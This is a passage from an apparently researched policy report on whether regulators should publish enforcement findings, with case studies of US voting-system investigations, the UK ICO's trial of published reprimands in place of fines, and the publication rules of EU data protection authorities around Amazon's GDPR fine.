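Withdrawal also ended the case before the EAC had ruled on whether customers had received the repair. A corrected version existed by May 2012, but the documents the EAC lists for the case, which end with its reply to the withdrawal request, include no count of the counties that installed it. A car recall, the closest counterpart in product safety, requires the manufacturer to repair vehicles already sold.

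TrustTheVote, a group that develops open voting technology, reported in *Voting System (De)Certification, Reloaded (Part 3 of 2)* (2011) that Cuyahoga County had got money back from ES&S and that all customers would be able to get a free update. But the repair then in progress failed in the field, and ES&S stopped testing it. It is not clear whether Rev. 3 was also free.

TrustTheVote had earlier worried that if the EAC decertified the old system just after certifying a newer one, counties might have to buy the upgrade, and ES&S would earn money from its own defect. R in the compliance inequality would then be negative, because the published finding would bring the company business. This risk is greatest when customers can't easily switch suppliers, as when a county has a multi-year contract and an election in three months.

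In January 2026 the EAC adopted another way to end a certification, an end-of-life review that lets it rescind the certification of systems no jurisdiction uses any more (*NOC 26 01 EOL Certification Review*, 2026). The first proposed list, which the EAC published in April from manufacturers' submissions (EAC, 2026), includes Unity 3.2.0.0 Rev. 3. Removing obsolete systems makes the register more accurate, but if an entry shows only "withdrawn" or "end of life" and doesn't link to the investigators' report, readers won't learn that the investigators found anything wrong.

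### The miscount in Williamson County

The other published investigation was much faster. On October 26, 2021, in a local election in Williamson County, Tennessee, the totals that some scanners printed at the close of voting did not match the number of ballots they had taken in. Officials confirmed the result with a hand count. The scanners were part of Dominion Voting Systems' Democracy Suite 5.5-B. Dominion had spent the previous year fighting false claims that it had rigged the 2020 presidential election.

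Voters in the county marked their choices on a touchscreen, which printed a ballot with a QR code for the scanner to read. If the scanner misread a code, it correctly rejected the ballot, but it could also turn on an internal marker for provisional ballots, which officials set aside until they confirm that the voter is eligible. The marker stayed on, so the scanner treated the ballots that followed as provisional too. It counted them on its screen and sent them to the county's central system but left them out of the printed totals. The *Engineer Change Order (ECO) Analysis Form* from the test laboratory Pro V&V describes the repair, a one-line code change that resets the marker before each ballot.

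The EAC opened a formal investigation on January 11, 2022 and sent staff to Tennessee that month. On February 14, Dominion supplied the information that identified the cause. It submitted the repair on February 18 and notified its customers on February 25. The EAC approved the repair on March 31 and announced its report, dated March 21, the next day (EAC 2022). The EAC had also notified officials in Alaska and Iowa, the two other states that had certified the same configuration. A related version, 5.5-C, received the same repair, according to the EAC's *DVS 100827*.

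Pro V&V's form also shows why technical detail is useful to outsiders. The laboratory says it tested 2,000 ballots, but its own breakdown adds up to 200 ballots, each scanned ten times. This is probably a slip, but outsiders could not have spotted it if the laboratory had reported only that the repair passed.

Publishing the finding did not stop others from exaggerating it. In October 2022, petitioners in Cherokee County, Georgia, asked a court to halt the use of voting machines there. In their *Amended Petition for Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order* (2022), they claimed that the county's scanners had the same errors as Williamson County's and that these errors caused a large percentage of votes to go uncounted or be reversed. But the EAC had found that the Tennessee scanners recorded the votes correctly but printed incomplete totals.

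### How the two companies compare

| | ES&S Unity 3.2.0.0 | Dominion D-Suite 5.5-B |
|---|---|---|
| Fault came to light | April 2010 | October 2021 |
| Formal investigation opened | March 2011 | January 2022 |
| EAC published its report | December 2011 | April 2022 |
| EAC approved a corrected version | May 2012 | March 2022 |
| Time from fault to approved correction | 25 months | 5 months |
| Certificate | Withdrawn by the company | Kept, with the repair |

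Dominion found the cause and repaired it before the EAC published its report, while ES&S was still working on a repair when the report came out. Publication may have pushed ES&S to finish, since it applied to test Rev. 3 a month later, having abandoned an earlier attempt in the autumn. But the company was already planning to combine its repairs into a later version, and the formal threat to decertify followed within weeks, so the effect of the publicity can't be separated from that of the threat.

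The contrast between the companies is no better evidence. Resetting one marker is easier than finding out why a scanner freezes at random. Dominion was also suing news organisations and lawyers over claims about its machines, which gave it an unusually strong reason to fix a real error quickly. In both cases the public knew about the fault before the EAC had investigated it.

Two investigations a decade apart are too few to measure the effect of publishing findings. The EAC posts the reports of its formal investigations, so there is no control group of similar manufacturers whose findings stayed private. There is also no penalty cutoff like the one Johnson used. The cases are useful mainly for showing how a publication rule works in practice.

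### The sealed report on the ImageCast X

Publishing a finding immediately may help attackers if it describes a weakness they could use. This problem arose in *Curling v. Raffensperger*, a lawsuit over Georgia's elections. The finding came from the plaintiffs' expert witness, University of Michigan computer scientist Alex Halderman, rather than a regulator, but the court had to decide when to release it, as a regulator would.

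Halderman spent twelve weeks testing the ImageCast X, the Dominion touchscreen that prints ballots with QR codes. With Drew Springall of Auburn University, he reported that someone with physical access to a touchscreen could install software that altered the codes, and that voters would not notice because they can't read a QR code. An attacker with access to a county's central election computer could also spread such software to many touchscreens. Halderman and Springall submitted their report in July 2021, and the court kept it under seal.

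In early 2022 the judge allowed them to share it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that coordinates responses to software flaws. On June 3, 2022, CISA published an advisory that listed nine vulnerabilities and the precautions officials should take. The agency reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities in an election. The advisory was only an outline, and election officials elsewhere who used the same touchscreen had waited eleven months for it.

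The court released a lightly redacted version of the full report on June 14, 2023, almost two years after it was written. In a joint statement that day, the EAC's commissioners noted that the agency had already certified fixes for the vulnerabilities. They also described plans for a voluntary programme of coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and the manufacturer gets time to repair it before the details become public.

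Dominion and Georgia's officials argued that the attacks were unrealistic. Dominion had commissioned a review from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which judged the attacks operationally infeasible if officials controlled access to the machines. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, objected that Halderman had worked in a laboratory with unlimited access. Halderman and Springall answered that access controls had already failed in January 2021, when allies of Donald Trump copied Dominion's election software in Coffee County, Georgia, with the help of local officials.

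The experts have the stronger argument, since MITRE's conclusion depended on a condition that at least one county had not met. But the dispute also exposed a gap in staged release. A certified fix existed, but Georgia announced that it would not install it until after the 2024 presidential election, so the technical report became public while the state was still using the vulnerable version. A rule that withholds technical details until there is a repair has to specify whether "repair" means that the manufacturer has written one, that a regulator has approved it or that customers have installed it. A deadline would also prevent the manufacturer and its customers from keeping the finding private by doing nothing.

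Officials may also withhold a finding because they dislike its conclusion. In August 2026, executives of Mojave Research, a company that had examined voting systems for the federal government, told the DEF CON security conference that this work had ended abruptly. *Voting machine researchers say federal work abruptly ended* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they had found weaknesses but no evidence that anyone had altered votes. They linked the pressure they then faced to Kurt Olsen, an adviser to President Trump, and said the government had previously been preparing to expand their work. If the researchers' account of their own dismissal is accurate, officials' discretion over publication put at risk both the worrying and the reassuring parts of the finding.

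The EAC is no longer a secure alternative. Derek Johnson's *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (2026) reported firings at the agency and new efforts by state officials to protect their elections without federal help.

### Publishing the finding or the whole file

The EAC attached 27 appendices to its ES&S report, including the company's bulletins, analysis of the freezes and answers to investigators' questions. Another American election regulator tried to publish its files in the same way and lost in court.

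The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law. Federal law requires the FEC to keep open cases confidential. When it closes a case, it must publish any settlement and any determination that no violation occurred. For many years, the FEC also opened the investigative file to the public under its own regulation.

In the 1990s Republican groups complained that the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, had illegally coordinated its election spending with the Democratic Party. The FEC demanded documents from both organisations, closed the case without pursuing a violation, and prepared to release thousands of pages, including plans for mobilising members, polling data, state-by-state strategies and the names of individual volunteers and staff. The two organisations sued to block the release.

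In *AFL-CIO v. FEC* (2003), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the regulation because the FEC had made no attempt to fit it to the First Amendment, which protects political association. The court did not read the statute as forbidding the release. Opening the files would discourage people from joining political groups and show rivals how those groups worked. It would also give opponents a reason to file complaints, because even a failed complaint could reveal the other side's plans.

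The court accepted that deterring violations and holding the FEC to account could justify publishing more than the statute required, but it rejected the automatic release of everything investigators had collected. The FEC responded in December 2003 by listing the kinds of documents it would publish from closed cases, such as complaints, responses, its lawyers' reports and settlement agreements. These let readers check how the FEC reached its decision without reading everything it had subpoenaed.

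The ruling protects a manufacturer less than it protects a union, because test results are not political association. A manufacturer would have to rely on trade secret or security arguments instead. But the incentive the judges noticed also exists in business. If complaining about a competitor could make its internal documents public, companies would complain more often and those under investigation would hand over less.

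### Published outcomes in the United Kingdom

The UK's Electoral Commission, which regulates party and campaign finance, is closer to the model the FEC was left with. It publishes the outcomes of its closed investigations, including those that end without a penalty, and names the party or campaigner, the suspected offence and any fine. In major cases it also publishes a full report. Most entries concern late or inaccurate accounts. The Commission can impose fines of up to 20,000 pounds per offence.

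The record contains little sign that publicity reformed the large parties. In March 2017 the Commission fined the Conservative Party 70,000 pounds for failures in its reports of campaign spending, and the case received national coverage. The Commission's chair warned that parties might come to treat such fines as a cost of doing business. In December 2021 the Commission fined the same party 17,800 pounds for failing to report a donation accurately and keep proper records, in a case about the refurbishment of the prime minister's flat. Two cases can't show what the party would have done without the publicity. No published study appears to have compared the later conduct of parties the Commission named with that of similar parties it didn't name.

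Publishing a fine before an appeal has also caused harm. In July 2018 the Commission announced that it had fined Darren Grimes, a young campaigner for leaving the European Union, the maximum of 20,000 pounds over spending in the 2016 referendum. A court overturned the fine on appeal a year later, but by then the announcement had made him nationally known as an offender. Publicity may be the most serious part of the penalty for an individual, while a party's treasurer can treat it as routine.

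## The UK trial of published reprimands in place of fines

In summer 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a reprimand of the Electoral Commission, itself a regulator, after hackers reached the personal data of about 44 million people. The ICO enforces UK data protection law, including against AI developers that use personal data. A reprimand is a formal statement that an organisation broke the law, and it carries no fine. The ICO would have fined the Commission about £1 million under its earlier policy, according to its *Post-implementation review* (2024).

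The ICO had changed that policy in June 2022, when it began a two-year trial of fining public bodies only in the most serious cases. It published its reprimands from December 2022. In the compliance inequality, F fell and q rose at about the same time. Most officials who had read the reprimands thought they worked, but many public bodies were barely aware of them.

### Why the ICO swapped fines for publicity

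John Edwards, who became Information Commissioner in January 2022, began to doubt fines when staff recommended one against an NHS trust. The money would have come out of services for the people whose data the trust had mishandled. In *How the ICO enforces*, Edwards (2022) added that fining a central government department only moves money within government. Of the European authorities that apply the same body of law, 37 percent do not fine public bodies and 33 percent impose reduced fines on them.

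The ICO was previously inconsistent about publishing reprimands. Its written policy promised to publish all formal outcomes by default, but its website said it would not usually publish reprimands. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO had not published the vast majority of those it issued up to November 2021. In November 2022 Edwards announced that the ICO would publish every reprimand issued since January 2022 unless it had a good reason not to. The ICO's director of investigations, Eckersley (2022), in *Providing certainty on how we enforce the laws we regulate*, gave national security and the risk of jeopardising an investigation as examples of such reasons. The rule also covers companies because the ICO thought it unfair to publish only public bodies' reprimands, according to the law firm Freshfields.

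Publication is a strong default but not mandatory, and the ICO has used its discretion. The ICO's *Processing of special category biometric data* omits the reprimanded organisation's name because of delays in the case and a pause in regulatory work during Covid-19. By the time of the review, the ICO had published 70 of the 77 reprimands it issued during the trial.

Edwards also wanted published reprimands to show organisations what a violation could cost them. Where the ICO would once have fined a public body, it would state the amount. It told the Department for Education, which had let an outside company use a database of learning records for commercial purposes, that the fine would have been 10 million pounds. Edwards called this a "tariff" for anyone thinking of saving money on compliance. The figure is a real warning to companies, but less so to other government departments, because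 the ICO had just said it would rarely fine public bodies.

### What the fines would have been

Of the 77 reprimands issued during the trial, 60 went to public bodies, up 54 percent from the previous two years. Reprimands to public bodies had already risen from 15 to 39 before the trial, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. The most common fault, in 21 cases, was disclosing personal data to someone who should not have had it.

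The ICO levied 1.2 million pounds in fines under the new policy and estimated that it would have levied 23.2 million without it. The table shows the cases behind those figures.

| Organisation | What went wrong | Fine considered (pounds) | Fine imposed (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education | Outside company used learning records | 10,030,000 | None |
| Sussex Police | App recorded all calls on work phones | 1,000,000 | None |
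| Surrey Police | App recorded all calls on work phones | 1,000,000 | None |
| Tavistock and Portman NHS trust | Group email revealed sensitive data | 784,800 | 78,400 |
| NHS Blood and Transplant | Development code released into a live system | 749,856 | None |
| Ministry of Defence | Group email revealed Afghans eligible for relocation | 700,000 | 350,000 |
| Cabinet Office | Addresses of honours recipients put online | 500,000 | 50,000 |
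| Dover Harbour Board | Social media group shared data on vehicle crime | 500,000 | None |
| NHS Highland | Group email revealed sensitive data | 35,000 | None |
| Police Service of Northern Ireland* | Spreadsheet revealed staff details | 5,600,000 | 750,000 |
| Hackney council* | Hackers encrypted 440,000 files | 1,350,000 | None |
| Electoral Commission* | Hackers reached data on 44 million people | 1,000,000 | None |

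*Decided after the trial ended.

Excluding the three later cases, the ICO considered fines totalling 15.3 million pounds and imposed about 480,000 pounds. The Department for Education accounts for two thirds of the 15.3 million. The fines considered were also proposals, which the ICO might have reduced after hearing the organisations' replies.

Only six of the trial's roughly 60 reprimands to public bodies appear in the table. The trial spared a few organisations a large fine, but for about nine in ten of the bodies, the likely alternative to a published reprimand was a private one, so the trial added publicity.

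### What officials said had changed

ICO economists who had not designed or run the trial carried out the review. They heard from more than 150 people outside the ICO, most of them data protection officers, who advise their organisations on complying with data protection law. They surveyed officers in central government and the devolved administrations of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and analysed 28 responses from November 2022 and 22 from July 2024. They also ran workshops, polled the chief operating officers of 11 large government bodies, and interviewed three organisations.

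An internal ICO team was judging its employer's policy, mostly by asking people with a stake in the answer, such as data protection officers, who gain influence when their bosses take the regulator seriously. The samples were small, and some departments sent several replies to the first survey, so the ICO's *Post-implementation review annexes* (2024) advise caution in comparing the two years. The research covered only public bodies, so it doesn't show how the 17 private organisations that received reprimands reacted.

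Eight of the 22 officers thought the ICO's increased engagement had improved compliance in their departments, and eight saw no difference. That question concerned the ICO's meetings and advice, not its published reprimands. The officers were more positive about the reprimands. Sixteen read them frequently, 20 considered them important for learning, and most thought they deterred breaches, mainly by damaging an organisation's reputation. Some doubted the deterrent effect because the press covered so few reprimands. Ten officers said their departments had introduced or improved procedures because of the trial, five said theirs had made changes for other reasons, and seven said theirs had made none.

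The best-documented changes followed a mistake at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system. Its staff had failed to black out personal information in child maintenance appeals. In July 2023, after the reprimand, the ICO asked the chief operating officers of other departments how they would avoid the same error, and in January 2024 it asked what they had done. Of ten respondents, seven had changed internal procedures, for example by giving data protection staff oversight of redaction. Four had tested their existing processes, four had retrained staff, and two had no progress to report. These answers are self-reported, but they describe specific actions. The departments also had a reason to act that ordinary readers of the ICO's website lack, because the ICO was going to ask again.

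Reprimands seem to have had less effect on the organisations they named. The DWP told the reviewers that it would have responded to its breach in the same way without the trial. A public body in one of the devolved nations received its reprimand two years after an email had exposed sensitive data, and by then it had fixed nearly everything the ICO raised. The Ministry of Defence, however, said that a reprimand over its backlog of requests from people seeking their own data had helped it get resources for a single system to handle them.

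*Statement on the public sector approach* (Edwards, 2024) lists other improvements that followed reprimands. A council revised its procedures to stop improper disclosure of children's information, and an NHS trust stopped sending sensitive information by bulk email. Many organisations start repairs as soon as they discover a breach, so the order of events doesn't show that the reprimands caused these changes. As in Johnson's study, the evidence of an effect is stronger for other organisations than for the one named.

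### Who heard about the reprimands

A published reprimand can deter other organisations only if they know about it. All 22 central and devolved government officers who were asked knew that the ICO published reprimands. In the wider public sector, which includes councils, hospitals, schools and police forces, about two thirds of those asked had at least some awareness of the reprimands or the trial. These people attended meetings with the ICO, so awareness among everyone else was probably lower. One organisation received a reprimand without ever learning that the trial existed.

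The ICO had put most of its effort into central government. Edwards spoke at meetings of the chief operating officers, which gave data protection officers a reason to brief their bosses beforehand. The data protection officers said they used the reprimands to get senior managers' attention, and that the published sums let them finally say what a breach might have cost.

Other public bodies mostly had to find the reprimands themselves. Officers complained that they could not easily search the website by topic and had little time to work out what each case meant for them. Between April 2023 and August 2024, views of 41 reprimands ranged from 345, for one issued to Nottinghamshire Police, to 2,790, for one issued to a primary school. Some of those views came from ICO staff. OSHA's press releases, by contrast, reached managers through papers they already read.

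News that the ICO had stopped fining spread more widely, and public bodies that had suffered a breach would cite the policy early in their conversations with the regulator. Officers in health and policing reported that senior managers now took the law less seriously, and several found it harder to argue for staff and money. One had not told colleagues about the trial so that they would keep fearing a fine. The ICO took 18 months to issue a fine that showed what it still considered serious enough to fine, and in the meantime some organisations concluded that it had stopped regulating them.

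The inequality shows why the same policy could have opposite effects. An official who knows about both changes sees F fall and qR rise, and may decide that the risk is as great as before, while one who has heard only about the fines sees only F fall, which amounts to a cut in penalties.

Because the ICO reduced fines and published reprimands for both groups, comparing them can't isolate the effect of publication. The comparison mainly shows the effect of the extra meetings and surveys, and even that is uncertain, because large departments answer to ministers and Parliament and probably had stronger data protection teams to begin with. Support was also mixed in central government. Four officers there said the trial had reduced their influence, and three said it had increased. Agreement with the policy fell from 93 percent in the first survey to 68 percent in the second.

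The ICO's records show that public bodies reported 11 percent more data breaches per quarter after the trial began. Central government was the only part of the public sector to report fewer in both years of the trial than in the year before it. Its reports fell from 220 to 169 in the first year, then rose to 200 in the second. Departments may have improved, or staff may have become slower to report breaches that could lead to a published reprimand. The numbers are too small to show which. The review did not compare public bodies with private companies, whose reprimands the ICO also published but whose fines it did not cut. That comparison could have helped to separate the effect of publicity from that of lower fines.

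### Too harsh or too weak

Lawyers objected that a published reprimand punishes an organisation without the safeguards that come with a fine. In *ICO's regulatory use of reprimands* (2023), Mishcon de Reya complained that the ICO had no apparent procedure for issuing reprimands and that recipients could not appeal. The ICO answered that organisations can respond to a notice of intent before it issues a reprimand and can ask a court for judicial review. Judicial review is a narrower remedy than an appeal because the court generally considers whether the regulator acted lawfully, not whether its finding was correct. In October 2025 the ICO began consulting on guidance about its enforcement procedures, according to the National Law Review's *UK ICO Seeks Feedback on New Draft Enforcement Guidance* (2025).

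Privacy campaigners made the opposite complaint. Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO* criticises "weak reprimands instead of fines" and points out that the regulator took regulatory action on one of 25,582 complaints in 2024. The ICO's figures suggest that such action was already rare before the trial. It took regulatory action on one of about 18,300 complaints against public bodies in the 18 months before the trial, and on none of about 18,900 in the 18 months after it began. Neither fines nor publicity can deter much when the chance of regulatory action is that low. Most reprimands presumably did not begin with a complaint, and often followed an organisation's report of its own breach.

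The regulator replied that it has other ways to hold public bodies to account. In the ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025), Edwards mentioned approaching senior officials directly and raising concerns with Parliament. He also wrote that the review had "reaffirmed that reprimands drive change". This goes further than the review, which found such change mainly in central government.

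### After the trial

Edwards decided in December 2024 to continue the policy. The ICO's *Public sector approach* (2025) lists what can still lead to a fine: serious harm to people, intent or a high degree of negligence, and earlier infringements, especially on a similar subject. An organisation that has been reprimanded therefore now risks a fine if it repeats its mistake.

Edwards announced his resignation in June 2026, and the Information Commission replaced the ICO on September 30. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) states that the commission has the same powers, but a board now makes the decisions that the commissioner used to make alone. The commission still issues announcements under the ICO's name.

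The ICO has continued to issue reprimands. In August 2026 it reprimanded ACRO, the criminal records office, for security failings that potentially exposed the data of up to 10,000 people, as Scottish Legal News reported. In October it reprimanded the Metropolitan Police over privacy failings linked to Auror, a platform for reporting retail crime. The force also received an enforcement notice, a legal order to change its practice, according to *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026). Two weeks later the ICO reprimanded Staffordshire Police over a breach of domestic abuse data, according to *ICO Reprimands Staffordshire Police After Domestic Abuse Breach* (Muncaster, 2026).

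The Home Office, which runs border control, received an enforcement notice in 2024 and then, on November 25, 2026, a reprimand over a new watch list system called Helios. When the system went live in October 2024, border staff had no working way to correct wrong records, and the errors led officers to wrongly detain people for extra checks. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer make the changes. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), the department introduced a temporary reporting system a year later and had removed about 5,000 incorrect records by March 2026. The ICO chose a reprimand partly because of these steps. Its announcement does not mention the earlier notice.

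Other departments have also faced enforcement more than once. The Ministry of Justice received two of the 41 reprimands published between April 2023 and June 2024. The Ministry of Defence received a reprimand and later a fine, though the emails behind the fine dated from 2021, before the reprimand. These cases show that publicity has not been enough to prevent repeated action against the largest departments. They don't prove that it failed, because large departments handle so much data that they would face repeated action under any policy.

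The ICO has started to approach the wider public sector more directly. During the trial, it gave only central government that kind of attention. Health organisations reported more than 300 cases of unauthorised access to records in 2026, many by staff who looked up people they knew. On November 12 the ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, wrote to more than 200 health leaders and asked each for a personal assurance that their safeguards worked, according to *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (ICO, 2026).

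## European data protection authorities with different publication rules

The ICO chose to publish its reprimands, but national law gives many data protection authorities in the European Union less choice. All 27 member states enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The regulation lists the authorities' powers, from warnings to bans, but does not mention publication, and each country can add further powers. An authority in one country may therefore name a company within days, while one in a neighbouring country has to keep a similar finding secret for years.

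The GDPR itself requires publication in one situation. When authorities disagree about a cross-border case, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles the dispute and must publish its decision. A decision published under this rule in 2023 showed that Ireland's regulator had not proposed to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and that the Board had overruled it. The resulting fine of 1.2 billion euros is the largest in *Executive Summary* (2026), the law firm CMS's annual review of GDPR enforcement.

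### Five national rules

| Country | What the authority publishes | Does it name the company? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Nearly all its decisions | Usually | After notifying the parties |
| France | Sanctions that its committee decides to publicise | Yes, often for two years | With the decision |
| Germany | Depends on the authority | Often not | Varies |
| Ireland | All fines, and other measures at its discretion | Yes | After the decision, sometimes with the full text later |
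| Luxembourg | Its decisions, often in anonymous form | Only as an extra sanction | After all appeals |

Spain has the broadest publication rule. Since January 2004 its agency has had to publish its decisions after notifying the parties. An instruction in the official gazette, the BOE (2005), justified this on the grounds that people need to know how the agency interprets the law. Spain's 2018 data protection law kept broad publication and also requires the gazette to publish the name, offence and penalty of any company fined more than one million euros. This threshold is public, unlike OSHA's press release cutoff, but companies would gain little by negotiating a fine just below it, because the decision would still appear on the agency's website.

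In France, publishing a decision is itself a sanction. The sanctions committee of the French authority, the CNIL, decides whether to publish each decision and how much to fine. In December 2020 it fined Amazon's main European company 35 million euros over advertising cookies, under a French law separate from the GDPR. It published the decision at once and promised to remove the company's name after two years, according to Amazon's appeal to the Conseil d'État (2022), France's highest administrative court, which rejected the appeal.

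Smaller French cases stay anonymous. A simplified procedure introduced in 2022 allows fines of up to 20,000 euros, and the law forbids the CNIL to publish these decisions. The CNIL does list the type of organisation, the breach and the amount. In 2024 it used the simplified procedure for 69 of its 87 sanctions.

Germany has a federal data protection authority and at least one in every state, and they differ in whether they name the companies they fine. Hamburg's authority named the clothing retailer H&M when it fined the company 35 million euros in 2020 for keeping records on employees' private lives. In 2023 Berlin's authority announced a fine of 300,000 euros on a bank, which it did not name, whose software had rejected a credit card application without a proper explanation.

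Ireland's data protection regulator supervises most of the large American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. It has issued nine of the ten largest GDPR fines, according to CMS. Irish law requires it to publish details of every fine, but a 2023 amendment lets it declare material from an open inquiry confidential and makes disclosing that material an offence. Privacy groups objected because the rule can also stop complainants from disclosing such material.

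### How the public learned of Amazon's fine

Luxembourg has the most restrictive of the five publication rules, which applied to what was then the largest GDPR fine. Amazon has its European headquarters there, so Luxembourg's National Commission for Data Protection (CNPD) handles complaints about the company from across the EU. In May 2018 La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, complained on behalf of more than 10,000 people that Amazon targeted ads at them without their free consent. The CNPD opened an investigation in April 2019. On July 15, 2021 it fined Amazon 746 million euros, gave it six months to change its practices and threatened a further 746,000 euros for each day of delay.

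The CNPD could not announce its decision on Amazon. CNPD's *Decision regarding Amazon Europe Core S.à r.l* (2021) reproduces the two relevant articles of national law. Under Article 42, staff face criminal penalties if they reveal confidential information that identifies a company under supervision. Under Article 52, publication is an extra sanction, which the CNPD may impose only after all appeals have ended and only if it would not do disproportionate damage.

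Two weeks later, Amazon itself revealed the fine in its quarterly report to American investors. Willkie's *Luxembourg data protection authority levies record fine against Amazon for GDPR violations* (2021) reports that the filing described the decision as "without merit". The company also told Bloomberg that there had been no data breach. La Quadrature du Net's *Amazon Fined 746 Million Euros Following Our Collective Legal Action* (2021) replied that this was beside the point because the complaint was about the advertising system. The CNPD then confirmed that it had made a decision and cited its duty of secrecy. As a result, the company that had broken the law gave the first official account of the case. A company without public investors would have had no quarterly report to file, and the public might have heard nothing.

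Other details came out in pieces, mostly from people whom Luxembourg's secrecy law did not cover.

| Date | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | *Wall Street Journal* | A draft fine of more than 425 million dollars |
| July 2021 | Amazon | The final fine and Amazon's plan to contest it |
| August 2021 | The CNIL, in a letter to La Quadrature du Net | The order to change practices, the deadline and the daily penalty |
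| December 2021 | Luxembourg's Administrative Tribunal | The GDPR articles breached and the wording of the orders |
| March 2025 | The same tribunal | Its judgment upholding the fine |
| March 2026 | Luxembourg's Administrative Court | Its judgment annulling the fine |

National Law Review noted at the time that the final fine was much higher than the reported draft. The CNPD had sent its draft to the other European authorities for their opinions, and it refused to show those documents even to Amazon. Because the authorities agreed without a formal dispute, the Board had no decision to publish. Readers could see why Meta's fine had risen, but the documents published in 2021 did not explain the increase in Amazon's.

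The December 2021 disclosure came from a ruling on Amazon's request to suspend the orders. Amazon argued that complying would take tens of thousands of hours of engineering work and that telling customers about the changes could damage their trust in the company. The president of the Tribunal administratif (2021) instead suspended the orders because they were too vague. They mostly told Amazon to obey particular GDPR articles and left the details to the 127 pages of reasoning. He suggested that the CNPD could have asked Amazon to propose specific measures, approved them and only then attached a daily penalty. Amazon could read the 127 pages, but other companies that targeted advertising in the same way couldn't, so they learned very little about how to comply from the largest GDPR fine yet.

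In March 2025 the tribunal rejected Amazon's appeal against the fine. CNPD (2025) noted that the judgment was public but that the authority still could not comment on the case. Amazon appealed again, and on March 12, 2026 the Administrative Court, the higher of the two courts, annulled the CNPD's entire decision. According to Paperjam (2026), the CNPD had not examined whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently, although the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in December 2023 that any GDPR fine requires one or the other. The CNPD had also imposed the fine almost automatically, without comparing it with the other sanctions available.

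The court nevertheless upheld most of the findings against Amazon. The company had relied on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets a firm use people's personal data without their consent if its reasons outweigh their interests. The court agreed that this did not justify Amazon's targeted advertising. It rejected the finding on the right to object, which lay outside the CNPD's investigation, according to PPC Land (2026).

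By January 2026 Amazon had switched to asking for consent, and both sides told the court that it now complied. CNPD (2026) credits its own action for the change. That may be right, but the courts had suspended the orders, Amazon was still contesting the fine, and the text of the decision was secret. Amazon also had other reasons to change. In October 2024, for example, Ireland's regulator publicly fined LinkedIn 310 million euros for relying on the same legal basis. This case suggests that a company can reform under an unpublished decision, but it is weak evidence of how much faster a published one would have worked.

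The CNPD is preparing a new decision with the other 26 national authorities. Its president, Tine Larsen, said on August 27, 2026 that it was examining whether there was negligence or intent and whether the fine and corrective measures were proportionate, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026). She gave no date for the new decision. The CNPD had ordered the original 127-page decision to be published once appeals ended, but the court annulled that order along with the rest of the decision, so the text may never be published.

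The Dutch authority handled a comparable case differently that same month. It decided on a Monday to fine Uber 825 million euros because the company's software had deactivated drivers' accounts without warning. Its spokesman confirmed the fine that Friday, as RTL Lëtzebuerg's *825 Milliounen Euro* (2026) reported.

### What the records of fines leave out

No official EU database covers all national GDPR decisions. Most researchers therefore use the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a website where CMS collects the fines it can find. By March 1, 2026, it held 3,062 cases, with fines totalling about 6.1 billion euros. The amount, the date or the name of the organisation was missing in 377 of them, and CMS believes the true number of cases is much higher.

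Publication rules affect which countries appear in the data. In *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance*, Ruohonen and Hjerppe (2020) tried to predict fine sizes from the text of the decisions. They could use only 294 cases, about 73 percent of those on the tracker at the time, because the others had no official document or lacked basic details. Many of the usable cases came from Spain, and German decisions were probably underrepresented. Some authorities published long, careful decisions and others only short press releases.

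*Investigating GDPR Fines in the Light of Data Flows* (Saemann, Theis and colleagues, 2022) is a larger study with the same problem. It classified 856 fines from July 2018 to September 2021 and found organisational failings in 601 and technical failings in 314. Spain accounted for 296 of the fines, or 35 percent, partly because it publishes almost everything. The number of fines also appeared to drop at the end of the period, but only because the tracker adds fines when they become public, which can be long after the decision.

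Amazon's fine distorts the totals even more. It made up 746 million of the 1,839 million euros in that study, or 41 percent. Without it, the average fine falls from about 2.1 million euros to 1.3 million. The largest fine in the data came from a decision that researchers couldn't read and a court later annulled. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's entry for the case, *ETid 778*, still lists the articles breached as "Unknown", although the tribunal's order quoted them in 2021.

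Counting fines is a poor way to compare authorities, even when the counts are complete. *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR*, which draws on survey responses from 18 authorities, found that some wanted to deter companies but lacked the staff or expertise. Others described their approach as mild but issued many fines, and these tended to have budgets linked to the fines they collected. If companies behave better in a country that publishes more, any of these differences could be the reason.

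### Whether published fines change conduct

Share prices are one measure of the reputational penalty. In *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (2021), Ford and colleagues studied 25 announcements of GDPR fines. Over the three days after an announcement, the companies' shares fell on average about 1 percent more than market movements would predict, and in almost all cases the lost value far exceeded the fine. Armour and colleagues also found that the shares of British financial firms fell when the firms had wronged their own customers.

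The estimate is fragile, though. A trillion-dollar company's shares often move by 1 percent on an ordinary day, which changes its value by ten billion dollars, far more than nearly any fine. With 25 cases, a few coincidences could produce much of the average. Amazon's shares, for example, fell by more than 7 percent the day after it disclosed its fine, but the same quarterly report contained disappointing sales, and the fine was worth only about 0.05 percent of the company's value.

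Evidence about other companies' behaviour is even more limited. The most direct figures come from the CNIL, which ran a campaign on cookies from 2020 to 2022. It published guidelines, gave websites until the end of March 2021 to comply, sent formal orders and publicly fined several large companies. In January 2022 it fined Google 150 million euros and Facebook 60 million because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. Within months, Google added a button to reject all cookies.

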